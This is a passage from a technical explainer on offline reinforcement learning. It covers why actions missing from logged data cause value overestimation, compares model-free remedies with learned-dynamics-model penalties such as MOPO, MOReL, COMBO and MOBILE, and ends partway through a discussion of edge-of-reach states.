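# Out-of-distribution actions in offline reinforcement learning: learned dynamics models and diffusion models compared

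## Why do actions missing from the data break offline reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time. At each step, a program called the agent observes the state of its environment (for a simulated robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an action (a set of motor torques) and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state. A policy, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action or a probability distribution over actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by γ^t for a reward t steps away. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

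An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gathers data as it learns, but an offline agent must learn its policy from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction with the environment during training. This is useful in hospitals and robotics laboratories, which already hold logs of past decisions and where testing a half-trained policy on patients or machinery is expensive or dangerous. Whatever produced the logs is called the behaviour policy, whether it was a human operator, a scripted controller or a mixture of partly trained agents. It may not have tried every action, and Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that the dataset may miss whole regions of the environment in which the trained policy must perform.

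Behavioural cloning copies the policy that collected the data, called the behaviour policy, by supervised learning. Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a better policy, so it has to estimate the value of actions that may not appear in the data. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) describe improving on the behaviour policy and staying close to it as conflicting aims, because value estimates become less reliable as the learned policy moves away from the data.

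### The Bellman update

Most methods judge actions with a critic, or Q-function: a neural network Q(s,a) that estimates the discounted future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Training runs through recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′), that is, a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state, and applies the Bellman update to each:

Q(s,a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

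The new estimate for (s,a) is the recorded reward plus the critic's current discounted estimate of the next state's value. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. A second step then shifts π towards actions with higher Q, and the two steps alternate.

The critic's update takes s, a, r and s′ from the dataset, but the action π(s′) comes from the policy being trained, so the pair (s′, π(s′)) may appear nowhere in the data. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the update changes the critic only at recorded pairs but computes its targets from the critic's values at other pairs, some of which are never updated. Suppose a car's logs show drivers always slowing to 30 km/h before a certain bend, and the policy proposes 90. The critic still returns a value for 90, extrapolated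 from what the network learned elsewhere. If that value happens to be high, it raises the estimate for the stretch of road before the bend, then for the stretch before that, and the policy moves further towards 90, with no crash in the data to correct the estimate.

An online agent that overestimates an action's value would try the action, collect the bad reward and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't do this because it learns from a fixed dataset. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this kind of misestimate extrapolation error and noted that it can even help online, because it leads the agent to explore where it knows least. They list three sources: state-action pairs absent from the data, next-state averages estimated from too few samples, and a training loss that weights pairs by how often they appear in the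 dataset, regardless of how often the current policy would encounter them.

The experiments trained an agent purely from stored data, using DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first dataset held a million steps from a run with heavy exploration noise, and the second held a million steps from a trained expert. In the third setting, the offline agent learned alongside a second DDPG agent, from the same experience that the second agent was collecting. In all three settings, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The third setting is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and data and differed only in which one chose the actions. With expert data, the offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert would not take.

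More data does not fix this problem. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its returns were negative while its estimated values were very large and positive, and enlarging the dataset did not close the gap. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "unlearning" for the typical learning curve, in which the return improves at first and then falls sharply as training continues. The fall resembles overfitting, but it persists with larger datasets, which should reduce overfitting.

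### How maximisation turns random error into overestimation

Extrapolation error can make a critic's estimate of an unseen action's value too low as easily as too high. The upward bias arises because the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

Suppose a state has ten actions, all with the same true value, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of the ten is on average about 1.54 above the true value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) uses this set-up to show that the bias grows with the number of actions. It also proves that the errors need not be independent for the largest estimate to be too high. If the ten errors sum to zero and their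 mean square is 1, the largest estimate is still at least √(1/9), or about 0.33, above the true value.

Now let the same thing happen at every backup, meaning every application of the update. If the critic's average bias is b, the next target inherits it, adds 1.54 from the maximisation, and discounts the sum:

b ← γ(b + 1.54)

With γ = 0.99, the bias is 1.5 after one backup, about 15 after ten and about 97 after a hundred, and it levels off at 0.99 × 1.54 / 0.01, or about 152. For comparison, a policy that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a true value of 100. At γ = 0.9 the same errors would level off near 14, so most of the bias at γ = 0.99 comes from the longer horizon.

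Several assumptions make this close to a worst case:

- All ten actions are equally good. If one of them were better than the rest by three standard deviations, the maximum would nearly always fall on it, and the bias per backup would drop below 0.1.
- The errors are independent across actions. A neural network shares its weights between similar actions, so their errors rise and fall together; a correlation of 0.75 between them would halve the bias.
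- The errors never shrink. At recorded actions training does shrink them, and online so does fresh experience.
- The policy finds the exact maximum at every next state. A policy network trained by gradient steps finds it only roughly.

In another respect, the example understates the problem. It assumes a fixed error and ten actions, but the error at an unseen action can grow along with the values around it, and a robot with continuous torques has infinitely many actions to choose from. Estimates can therefore diverge instead of settling at 152.

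A uniform bias would also do no harm, because adding the same amount to every estimate leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, as van Hasselt and colleagues note. Offline, the bias is almost inevitably uneven, since the data limits the estimates only for recorded actions. Uneven bias can hurt online too. In the Atari games where the critic of the DQN algorithm overestimated most, its scores fell when the overestimation began. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Double DQN, which chooses the action with one network and evaluates it with another. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that this partly reduces the bias. Offline, Double DQN has a further weakness, because both networks learned from the same dataset and neither was trained on the missing action.

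### Rare actions, unsupported actions and unseen states

An out-of-distribution action, which many papers call out-of-sample, is one that the behaviour policy would rarely or never take in the given state. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) bounds the sampling error at a state-action pair by a constant divided by the square root of the number of times the pair appears in the data. The bound after a hundred visits is therefore a tenth of the bound after one. With zero visits the formula is undefined, so the paper substitutes a very large constant. More data would improve the noisy estimate for a rare action, but the value of an action the behaviour policy never takes stays unknown however long the logging continues.

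The support is the set of state-action pairs to which the data gives non-negligible probability. The 2019 paper by Kumar and colleagues requires the learned policy to give zero probability to any action whose probability under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold ε, but lets it assign any probabilities to the remaining actions. Requiring the policy to stay close to the behaviour distribution is stricter. If the behaviour policy acts almost at random, a policy that must resemble it also acts almost at random, whereas a policy that need only stay in the support can choose the best action every time. A low ε admits actions whose values are poorly estimated, while a high ε may exclude the optimal action.

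When offline training uses only recorded states, the Bellman update evaluates the critic at a state s′ from the dataset, so only the action can be unfamiliar. At test time, however, the policy can drift into states missing from the data, where its actions may be arbitrary. Levine and colleagues note that keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy also limits this drift, but the guarantee is weak. A divergence of ε between the policies allows a divergence of order ε/(1−γ)² between the states they visit, and at γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000. A method that also trains on imagined states can encounter unfamiliar states during training too.

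### Remedies without a model of the environment

Model-free methods, which never learn to predict the environment, have three main answers to the missing actions, and one well-known algorithm for each serves as a reference point in later comparisons. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from the paper by Fujimoto and colleagues, constrains the policy. A generative model trained on the data proposes actions that resemble recorded ones, a small network adjusts them within a narrow range, and the critic picks the highest-rated. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from the 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues, lowers the values instead. It adds a penalty to the critic's loss,

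α · ( E over a∼μ of Q(s,a) − E over a∼data of Q(s,a) )

where μ is a distribution that favours actions with high current estimates and α sets the strength. The penalty pushes down whichever actions look best and pushes recorded ones back up. For a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, a lower bound on its true value. Papers call this deliberate lowering pessimism or conservatism.

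Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov and colleagues, learns only from dataset actions. It trains a second network V(s) on recorded pairs with a lopsided squared error, which gives weight τ to cases where Q(s,a) exceeds V(s) and 1 − τ to the others. At τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, the high cases count nine times as much, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action in the support. The critic then learns from r + γV(s′), which no longer includes the policy's action π(s′). IQL trains the policy last, by imitating the recorded actions with more weight on those with a high Q relative to V.

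### The benchmarks

D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is the test suite on which most of the field reports results. Its locomotion tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d) use data from a random policy, from a half-trained "medium" policy, from the medium policy's training history ("medium-replay") and from an equal mix of medium and expert data. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot moves through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. The data comes from a controller that follows a planner's waypoints, often to destinations other than the goal, so the policy has to combine parts of different trajectories. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that data collected this way also has narrow coverage. In Adroit, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom has to turn a pen, open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball, and the human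 datasets hold only 25 demonstrations per task.

D4RL reports a normalised score, 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return), so a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. In the reference values listed in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a random Hopper policy returns −20 and the expert 3,234, so a return of 1,607 scores 50. A policy that outperforms the expert scores above 100. On AntMaze the score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. *Minari* (2026) reports that D4RL is still the default benchmark, although it depends on simulator software that nobody maintains. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues regenerated its datasets on current software for that paper. On the new AntMaze data, IQL averages 48.6, behavioural cloning 47.0 and CQL 31.9. In a simpler maze with a rolling ball, CQL does better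 than IQL, scoring 76.5 to IQL's 44.8.

*NeoRL* (2021) targets conditions closer to industrial practice, with small datasets, random dynamics, and behaviour policies that seldom stray from safe actions. According to *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), its successor NeoRL2 adds time delays and external disturbances in tasks modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare.

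*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with 85 datasets for locomotion, manipulation and drawing, originally to test policies that must reach any goal on request. Researchers now also use it for ordinary reward maximisation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses single-task variants in which each environment has five fixed goals with their own reward labels, so ten standard environments make fifty tasks.

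### Two strategies for the missing actions

The two families of methods compared below handle the unreliable term Q(s′, π(s′)) differently. One trains a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action, and lets the policy act inside it, so that an action absent from the data at least gets a simulated outcome. The model is trained on the same data and also has to extrapolate, so most of these methods subtract a penalty where its predictions are uncertain.

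The other family generates only actions that the data supports. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise step by step, can closely imitate a complicated mixture of behaviours, so the critic seldom has to evaluate unfamiliar actions. BCQ took the same approach earlier with an older kind of generative model. Such a policy can still improve on the behaviour policy by choosing the better recorded actions and stitching them together across time. If the best action lies outside the data's support, only the dynamics model has a chance of finding it, and only if its prediction there happens to be right.

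## How do learned dynamics models keep a policy from exploiting unseen actions?

A dynamics model also has to extrapolate, so model-based methods need a way to lower the value of actions whose predicted outcomes are unreliable. They differ mainly in how they do this, and most share the same training loop.

### The training loop

Most of these methods start from MBPO, a 2019 algorithm for agents that can keep collecting data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted it to a fixed dataset, and many later methods keep their procedure:

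1. Train seven neural networks separately on the dataset. Each takes a state and an action and outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward. Keep the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions.
2. Pick a state from the dataset and let the current policy choose an action. Pick one of the five networks at random and sample a next state and reward from its distribution. Continue from the predicted state for h steps (1 or 5 in the D4RL experiments).
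3. Store these imagined transitions in a second dataset.
4. Train an actor-critic algorithm, here SAC, on batches that mix both datasets. In MOPO 5% of each batch is real and 95% imagined.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated policy. The ensemble does not change.

The 5% of real transitions in the training data makes little difference. When Yu and colleagues trained plain MBPO on model-generated transitions alone, its score stayed within one standard deviation of the mixed version's on 9 of 12 tasks.

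In the previous section's example, the car's policy proposes 90 km/h for a bend that every logged driver took at 30. Model-free training never updates the critic's estimate for 90. In the loop above, a rollout starting just before the bend tries 90, the model predicts what happens, and the critic's estimate moves towards that prediction. The model also has an easier learning problem than the critic, because it uses ordinary supervised learning and every recorded transition supplies a target, including the many with no reward. Even without any safeguard, MBPO scored 47.3 on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data in these experiments, where SAC scored −2.4.

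Rollouts stay short because each step starts from the previous prediction, so errors compound. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured this on ANYmal-D, a simulated four-legged robot. A model trained to predict 8 steps ahead had an average error of 0.274 over 32-step forecasts and 0.458 over 160-step forecasts, in units of the data's standard deviation. Short rollouts also have a drawback, since Sims and colleagues found that the standard methods fail with the same short rollouts even when the model is perfect.

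### Model exploitation

A dynamics model fitted to a finite dataset is wrong for some states and actions. Because policy training maximises predicted return, it tends to lead the policy to places where the model wrongly predicts a high reward, or a safe path to a state that earns one. Researchers call this model exploitation. Model-free training inflates the critic's estimates in the same way, by favouring actions whose values the critic overestimates.

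Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, trained a policy inside a learned dynamics model with no safeguard against exploitation. At first the policy did about as well as the model-free methods of the time. After a few hundred updates, its return in the real environment fell quickly on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where a few badly coordinated actions can tip the robot over.

Exploitation does more damage the further the task draws the policy from the data. Yu and colleagues took data from a HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that the robot also had to jump. With their safeguard, the average return was 4,017. Without it, the average was −981, with a standard deviation of 5,625 over six training runs, so some runs did well and others collapsed. In a second task, a four-legged "ant" that had been trained to run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30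 degrees. The returns were 2,531 with the safeguard and 19 without. On ordinary HalfCheetah medium-replay data, the safeguard made almost no difference to the average (6,406 against 6,409), but it made the runs much more consistent.

### MOPO's lower bound

To keep a policy from exploiting unseen actions, MOPO subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward. Its justification starts from an exact expression for the difference between the policy's return under the model and its true return.

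Let J(π) be the policy's true expected return, Ĵ(π) its return inside the model, and V(s) its true value from state s. For any state and action, define

G(s,a) = E[V(s′)] under the model − E[V(s′)] under the real environment

This is the error in the value of the next state that comes from using the model for a single step. Now imagine running the policy for j steps in the model and then switching to the real environment for good. With j = 0 the return is J(π), and as j grows it approaches Ĵ(π). Moving the switch one step later changes only which of the two generates a single transition, so it changes the return by γ^(j+1) times the average of G at step j. Adding up all these changes gives

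Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · Σ γ^t E[G(s_t, a_t)]

where the average runs over states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. Moving the terms around and replacing G by its absolute value gives a lower bound on the true return:

J(π) ≥ Σ γ^t E[ r(s_t, a_t) − γ|G(s_t, a_t)| ]

G still depends on V, which nobody knows. But if no reward exceeds r_max in size, then no value exceeds r_max/(1−γ). So |G(s,a)| is at most r_max/(1−γ) times d(s,a), a measure of the distance between the model's next-state distribution and the real one. (Formally, d is the largest difference between the two in the expected value of any function that stays between −1 and 1.)

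The last step assumes a function u(s,a) that is at least as large as d(s,a) at every state and action. Setting λ = γ·r_max/(1−γ) then gives

J(π) ≥ Σ γ^t E[ r(s_t, a_t) − λu(s_t, a_t) ]

The right-hand side is the policy's return in the model with r − λu as the reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it, and the policy's return in the real environment will be at least as high as this penalised return.

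Yu and colleagues also show that, for every policy π, the best policy under the penalised reward has a true return of at least J(π) − 2λU(π), where U(π) is the discounted total of u along π's imagined rollouts. For the behaviour policy, U should be small because the model should be accurate where that policy goes, so the learned policy should be at most slightly worse than the behaviour policy. The bound doesn't forbid unseen actions, but for a policy that leaves the data, the guarantee is useful only if that policy's return advantage over the behaviour policy exceeds 2λU.

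If u is only an ensemble's disagreement, the assumption that u is at least d everywhere can fail. The formula for the gap and the limit on V still hold, since they apply to any model. Disagreement, the spread among the networks' predictions, measures only how differently the networks extrapolate. Suppose all five networks learned from cars that took the bend at 30, and all five wrongly predict that a car doing 90 also stays on the road. Their disagreement is then close to zero while d is close to its maximum, so the penalised return can be far above the true return.

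MOPO's u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own output, although descriptions of the method often suggest that it is disagreement. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this u has no theoretical guarantee. It fails at the same step, because no recorded transition trains a network to predict a large standard deviation for an action missing from the data. They also tested a variant that uses disagreement, which scored about the same on two D4RL datasets and somewhat lower on the jumping and angled-running tasks (3,577 against 4,017, and 2,256 against 2,531).

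### Choosing λ

Suppose that in some state the dataset contains an action with reward 1.0 and u = 0.05, and the policy could instead choose an unseen action with predicted reward 1.6 and u = 0.9. This example ignores what happens after the action.

| | Recorded action | Unseen action |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Uncertainty u | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Penalised reward at λ = 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
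| Penalised reward at λ = 0.5 | 0.975 | 1.15 |

The recorded action scores higher at λ = 1 and the unseen action scores higher at λ = 0.5, with the ranking changing at λ ≈ 0.71. If the unseen action's true reward is 1.4, setting λ = 1 misses an improvement, but if it is 0.2, setting λ = 0.5 makes the policy exploit a model error. The dataset can't be used to distinguish these cases because it contains no trial of that action.

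The theory prescribes a value for λ, but it is hard to use. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, λ = 0.99/0.01 = 99, so even a distance d of 0.01 would cancel almost all of the maximum reward for a step. MOPO's experiments used values between 0.5 and 5, but these aren't comparable to 99 because the practical u measures spread in the predicted state rather than distance between distributions. Yu and colleagues tuned λ instead, trying 1 and 5 on most datasets, paired with rollout lengths of 1 and 5, and reported the best result.

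Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, searched much more widely, varying the type of penalty, λ, the rollout length and the number of networks separately for each dataset. The best λ ranged from 0.21 on Walker2d's random data to 39 on Hopper's medium-expert data, and the best rollouts were often 40 steps or longer. The tuned method was still essentially MOPO, but its average D4RL locomotion score rose from 34.2 to 65.2, about level with the published averages of MOReL and COMBO, two competing designs described below. These scores are now dated, but they suggest that much of the early gap between methods came from tuning. The tuning required querying the environment, which is awkward for an offline method, and Lu and colleagues hope for evaluation techniques that avoid this. They also tried a single configuration for every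 dataset, with 20-step rollouts and a λ that adjusts itself during training, and still scored 43% above MOPO.

### Four alternatives to the reward penalty

**MOReL** (Kidambi et al.) replaces the graded penalty with a cut-off. It divides state-action pairs into known ones, where the model's error is guaranteed to be below some α, and unknown ones. An unknown pair sends the imagined agent to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every step. Suppose the threshold on u is 0.5, κ = 2 and γ = 0.99. The unseen action in the table would then receive its reward of 1.6 once and lose 198 in discounted reward afterwards, so no plausible prediction could make it attractive. In practice, MOReL again uses a heuristic to decide which pairs are known, comparing the largest distance between any two of four networks' predictions with a tuned threshold.

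MOReL has a guarantee similar to MOPO's, but it also limits how much return the method can lose by being pessimistic. With unlimited data, the loss relative to the best possible policy is at most 2R/(1−γ) times the average of γ^T, where R is the largest reward and T is the number of steps before the best policy first meets an unknown pair. This limit shrinks as T grows. For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, where the highest possible return is 100, it is about 73 if T is 100 and 1.3 if T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no offline algorithm can improve on this limit by more than a logarithmic factor. The bound on how much the pessimistic model can overestimate a policy's return is much weaker. For the same R and γ it is 19,800 × α, so α would have to be about 0.0005 to keep the error below 10. In their experiments, however, the return in the pessimistic model never rose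 far above the real one.

A hard stop prevents a policy from briefly leaving familiar states, whereas Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty lets it take a few risky steps and return. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the hard stop but gives zero reward from then on, while MOReL often adds a large negative reward. Zero reward discourages a policy only if it would otherwise have earned positive reward.

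**COMBO** needs no uncertainty estimate. Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *COMBO*, take the penalty from conservative Q-learning and apply it to imagined data:

β · ( E over imagined pairs of Q(s,a) − E over dataset pairs of Q(s,a) )

Conservative Q-learning lowers the value of unfamiliar actions in recorded states, while COMBO lowers the value of the actions the policy takes in imagined states. If the critic stores a separate value for each state-action pair, COMBO's penalty changes a pair's value by −β(ρ − d)/d_f at each update. β sets the strength of the penalty, ρ is the pair's share of the imagined data, d is its share of the real data, and d_f is its share of the mixture the critic trains on. If the mixture is even, a pair that makes up 2% of the imagined data and 0.5% of the real data loses 1.2β, a pair with those shares reversed gains 1.2β, and an imagined pair absent from the real data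 loses 2β.

For a large enough β, the critic's average value over starting states is a lower bound on the true one. The penalty depends on how often a state-action pair occurs, so COMBO lowers the value of an unseen action as much when the model's prediction is correct as when it is wrong. COMBO still did well in tests that required new behaviour. On the jumping HalfCheetah task it scored 5,309, against 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. When a robot arm had to close a door after learning from data about opening it, COMBO succeeded 98% of the time and MOPO 66%.

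**RAMBO** builds pessimism into the model. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) trains the policy to raise its return and the model to lower that return by changing its predicted transitions. The model must also fit the recorded data, which limits these changes. At a recorded action, falsely predicting a bad next state would increase the model's error on the data. No data constrains the prediction at the unseen action with predicted reward 1.6, so training can move the predicted next state towards a bad one. RAMBO needs no separate u, but it does need a weight that balances lowering the return against fitting the data, and choosing this weight is a problem similar to choosing λ.

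**MOBILE** penalises uncertainty in the Bellman target instead of uncertainty about the next state. In *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that uncertainty about the next state is an imprecise proxy for the error that matters, which is in the Bellman target. Their method computes a target from each network's predicted next state and penalises the spread among the targets. Suppose five networks predict very different next states, but the critic values each one at 50. A penalty on disagreement about the next state would be large, while MOBILE's would be zero. Now suppose the predictions are nearly identical, but one puts the robot just past its tipping point, and the critic values the states at 50, 50, 50, 50 and 10. The predicted states barely differ, but their values have a standard deviation of 16, which MOBILE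 would penalise. Sun and colleagues report that their measure is significantly closer to the true Bellman error than the alternatives they compared. Its weakness is that it relies on the critic, whose estimates at unfamiliar states may be wrong.

### How closely uncertainty estimates track real error

All the designs that use u depend on u being large where the model is wrong. Lu and colleagues tested this for six versions of u. In one test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured their errors on data that other policies had collected in the same environment. In the second, which was closer to actual use, they trained policies inside the model with no penalty, chose the five whose imagined returns most exceeded their real ones, and replayed those imagined trajectories step by step in the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between u and the true error, where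 1 means u orders the errors perfectly and 0 means it gives no information.

| Version of u | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploited rollouts | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploited rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
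| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The standard deviation in the third row combines the networks' disagreement with the spread that each predicts, and it did best throughout. The last two rows come from methods designed for other settings, and Lu and colleagues suspect that these measures are too sensitive to the details of each network's predicted distribution. On HalfCheetah, the estimates got worse on rollouts that exploit the model, which are the ones a safeguard has to catch. In a method that multiplies u by λ, the size of the penalty should also follow the size of the error, so u has to do more than rank the errors correctly. On those HalfCheetah rollouts, the linear correlation between u and the error was only about 0.5, so u accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in the error.

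Errors in these rollouts came in spikes, and a rollout could recover from one and return to realistic states. That favours a soft penalty over a hard stop, and helps explain why long rollouts worked once λ was high enough. When used to detect the worst 1% of steps, the better measures ranked a random spike above a random ordinary step about 93% of the time. But because spikes are rare, average precision was only about 0.25, or roughly three false alarms for each true one. The measures were worse at recognising steps that were merely far from the data. An ensemble can make confident, correct predictions about state-action pairs unlike any in the data, and a policy can benefit from using those actions, which a rule that keeps it close to the data would forbid.

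The benefit shrank as Yu, Thomas and colleagues increased the angle of the ant's target direction. At 30 degrees, the policy beat the best trajectory in the data. At 45 degrees, it fell short of the best trajectory but beat the average one by a wide margin. At 60 degrees, it did no better than the average trajectory, and at 90 degrees its return was negative.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues are more pessimistic about uncertainty estimates. They fitted a linear regression from MOPO's u to the true model error on the jumping and angled-running tasks, found that u predicted the error poorly, and suggested that this might be the main reason why MOPO scored lower than COMBO there. An experiment in the MOPO paper counts against that explanation. When the true prediction error replaced u as the penalty, the return on the jumping task was 3,819, slightly below the 4,017 with u and well below COMBO's 5,309.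 Unless λ was badly set for the true error, better estimates alone would not have closed that gap. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, using the true error raised the return by only about 9%.

### Newer estimates

*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-Based Conservatism* (Kim and Oh, 2023) shows that the model's estimation error shrinks as a state-action pair appears more often in the data, and bases the pessimism on that frequency. Continuous states almost never repeat exactly, so the method uses hash codes to put similar pairs into the same bin. Counting avoids the case where five networks agree on the same mistake, but it penalizes rare pairs even when the model predicts their outcomes correctly. *VIPO* (ICML 2026) tries to improve the model itself by adding a training term that shrinks the gap between values learned directly from the data and values computed through the model.

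Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, distinguish uncertainty caused by gaps in the data from uncertainty that remains because a finite dataset fits several environments equally well. A penalty on the spread of predictions does not help the policy identify which environment it might be in. Their method, PhyB, draws an ensemble from a larger pool of trained models. For each state and action, it keeps the k models that predict the lowest next-state values and averages those values, giving lower ones more weight. Suppose three models give 40, 48 and 50. With the temperature that controls the weighting set to 5, the weights are about 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, and the average is 42.2. The plain average is 46, and a worst-case method would use 40, which Lin and colleagues consider too conservative. A higher temperature or a larger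 k makes the estimate less pessimistic, so the degree of caution can vary smoothly.

PhyB also has a lower-bound guarantee. Like MOPO's, it depends on an assumption about the ensemble, in this case that the ensemble contains the true dynamics with high probability. Lin and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy with good coverage and a large pool of models. But if every network in the pool makes the same wrong prediction about the bend at 90 km/h, drawing more of them does not help.

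Robotics groups have applied the ensemble penalty to larger models with memory. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalised reward with PPO, a training algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy, to train controllers for real robots from recorded data. Zymla and colleagues build on that design and use ensemble disagreement earlier, while the model is still learning. They cut off a multi-step prediction once the disagreement among five output heads passes a threshold calibrated in a warm-up phase. Compared with always predicting 32 steps, this reduced rollout computation by 72% and the error on 160-step forecasts from 0.429 to 0.389. They prefer the ensemble to an estimator that reruns a single network with random units switched off, because that estimator triggered the cut-off clearly only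 at an extreme setting.

They then trained a policy in the finished model with the MOPO-style penalty. In simulation, raising λ closed the gap between the model's predicted return and the policy's actual return. They did not test the policy on a physical robot. They also could not repeat the earlier offline results, because the released code covers only online training and the dataset is not public.

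## Is model error really what makes model-based methods fail?

Model error is not the only reason model-based methods fail. When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator that defines the benchmark tasks, the methods performed very poorly on most datasets. The penalties described so far are based on the assumption that a policy trained inside a dynamics model does badly in the real environment because the model is wrong. If that were the only reason, a more accurate model would always help, and a perfect one would need no penalty.

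### Training inside a perfect model

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with a perfect one and kept the rest of the training loop, including its short rollouts from recorded states. A perfect model has no ensemble whose members could disagree, so the penalties of MOReL and MOBILE become zero. MOPO's penalty also becomes zero, because the simulated robots move deterministically and there is no predicted spread to penalise. Without their penalties, all three methods run the same loop, so one set of runs can stand for every method that adds such a penalty to short rollouts.

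The table gives normalised scores on D4RL, averaged over six training runs. The last column belongs to RAVL, a remedy described below.

| Dataset | Learned model, MOBILE's penalty | Perfect model, penalty zero | Perfect model, RAVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
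| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

HalfCheetah scores mostly hold up after the change. Hopper loses almost all of its score on two of its three datasets, and all three Walker2d scores end up below 8, not far above a random policy's. A bad policy may lower the score less on HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early, than on the other two robots, where a fall ends the episode.

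On Walker2d's medium-expert data, Sims and colleagues also averaged the learned model's predictions with the perfect model's, gradually increasing the perfect model's weight. MOPO's score fell as the model became more accurate, even though they retuned λ along the way.

The experiment does not cover every method in the previous section. COMBO's penalty depends on how often a state-action pair occurs in the imagined and the real data, so it would remain even with a perfect model. MOPO's penalty would also remain if the environment were random, because a perfect model of a random environment still predicts a spread of outcomes.

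### States that a rollout reaches only on its last step

A perfect model differs from online training in one respect here: the rollouts are short. To see why that matters, picture four states in a row, A, B, C and D. Each action either moves the agent one state to the right or leaves it where it is. The dataset contains only A and B, and rollouts last two steps. If the policy always moves right, the model produces these transitions:

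| Rollout starts in | First transition | Second transition |
|---|---|---|
| A | A → B | B → C |
| B | B → C | C → D |

Each transition updates the critic's value at the state on the left of the arrow, using a target computed from its value at the state on the right. A, B and C each appear on the left at least once, but D appears only on the right, so the critic's estimate for D affects the other estimates and no update ever corrects it. One rollout ends at C, but the other passes through C on its way to D, so the critic still learns about C. More imagined data doesn't help with D, because it is two moves from the nearest recorded state and rollouts stop when they reach D, before the agent can try an action there.

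Sims and colleagues call D an edge-of-reach state, which they define as one that some policy can reach on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier.

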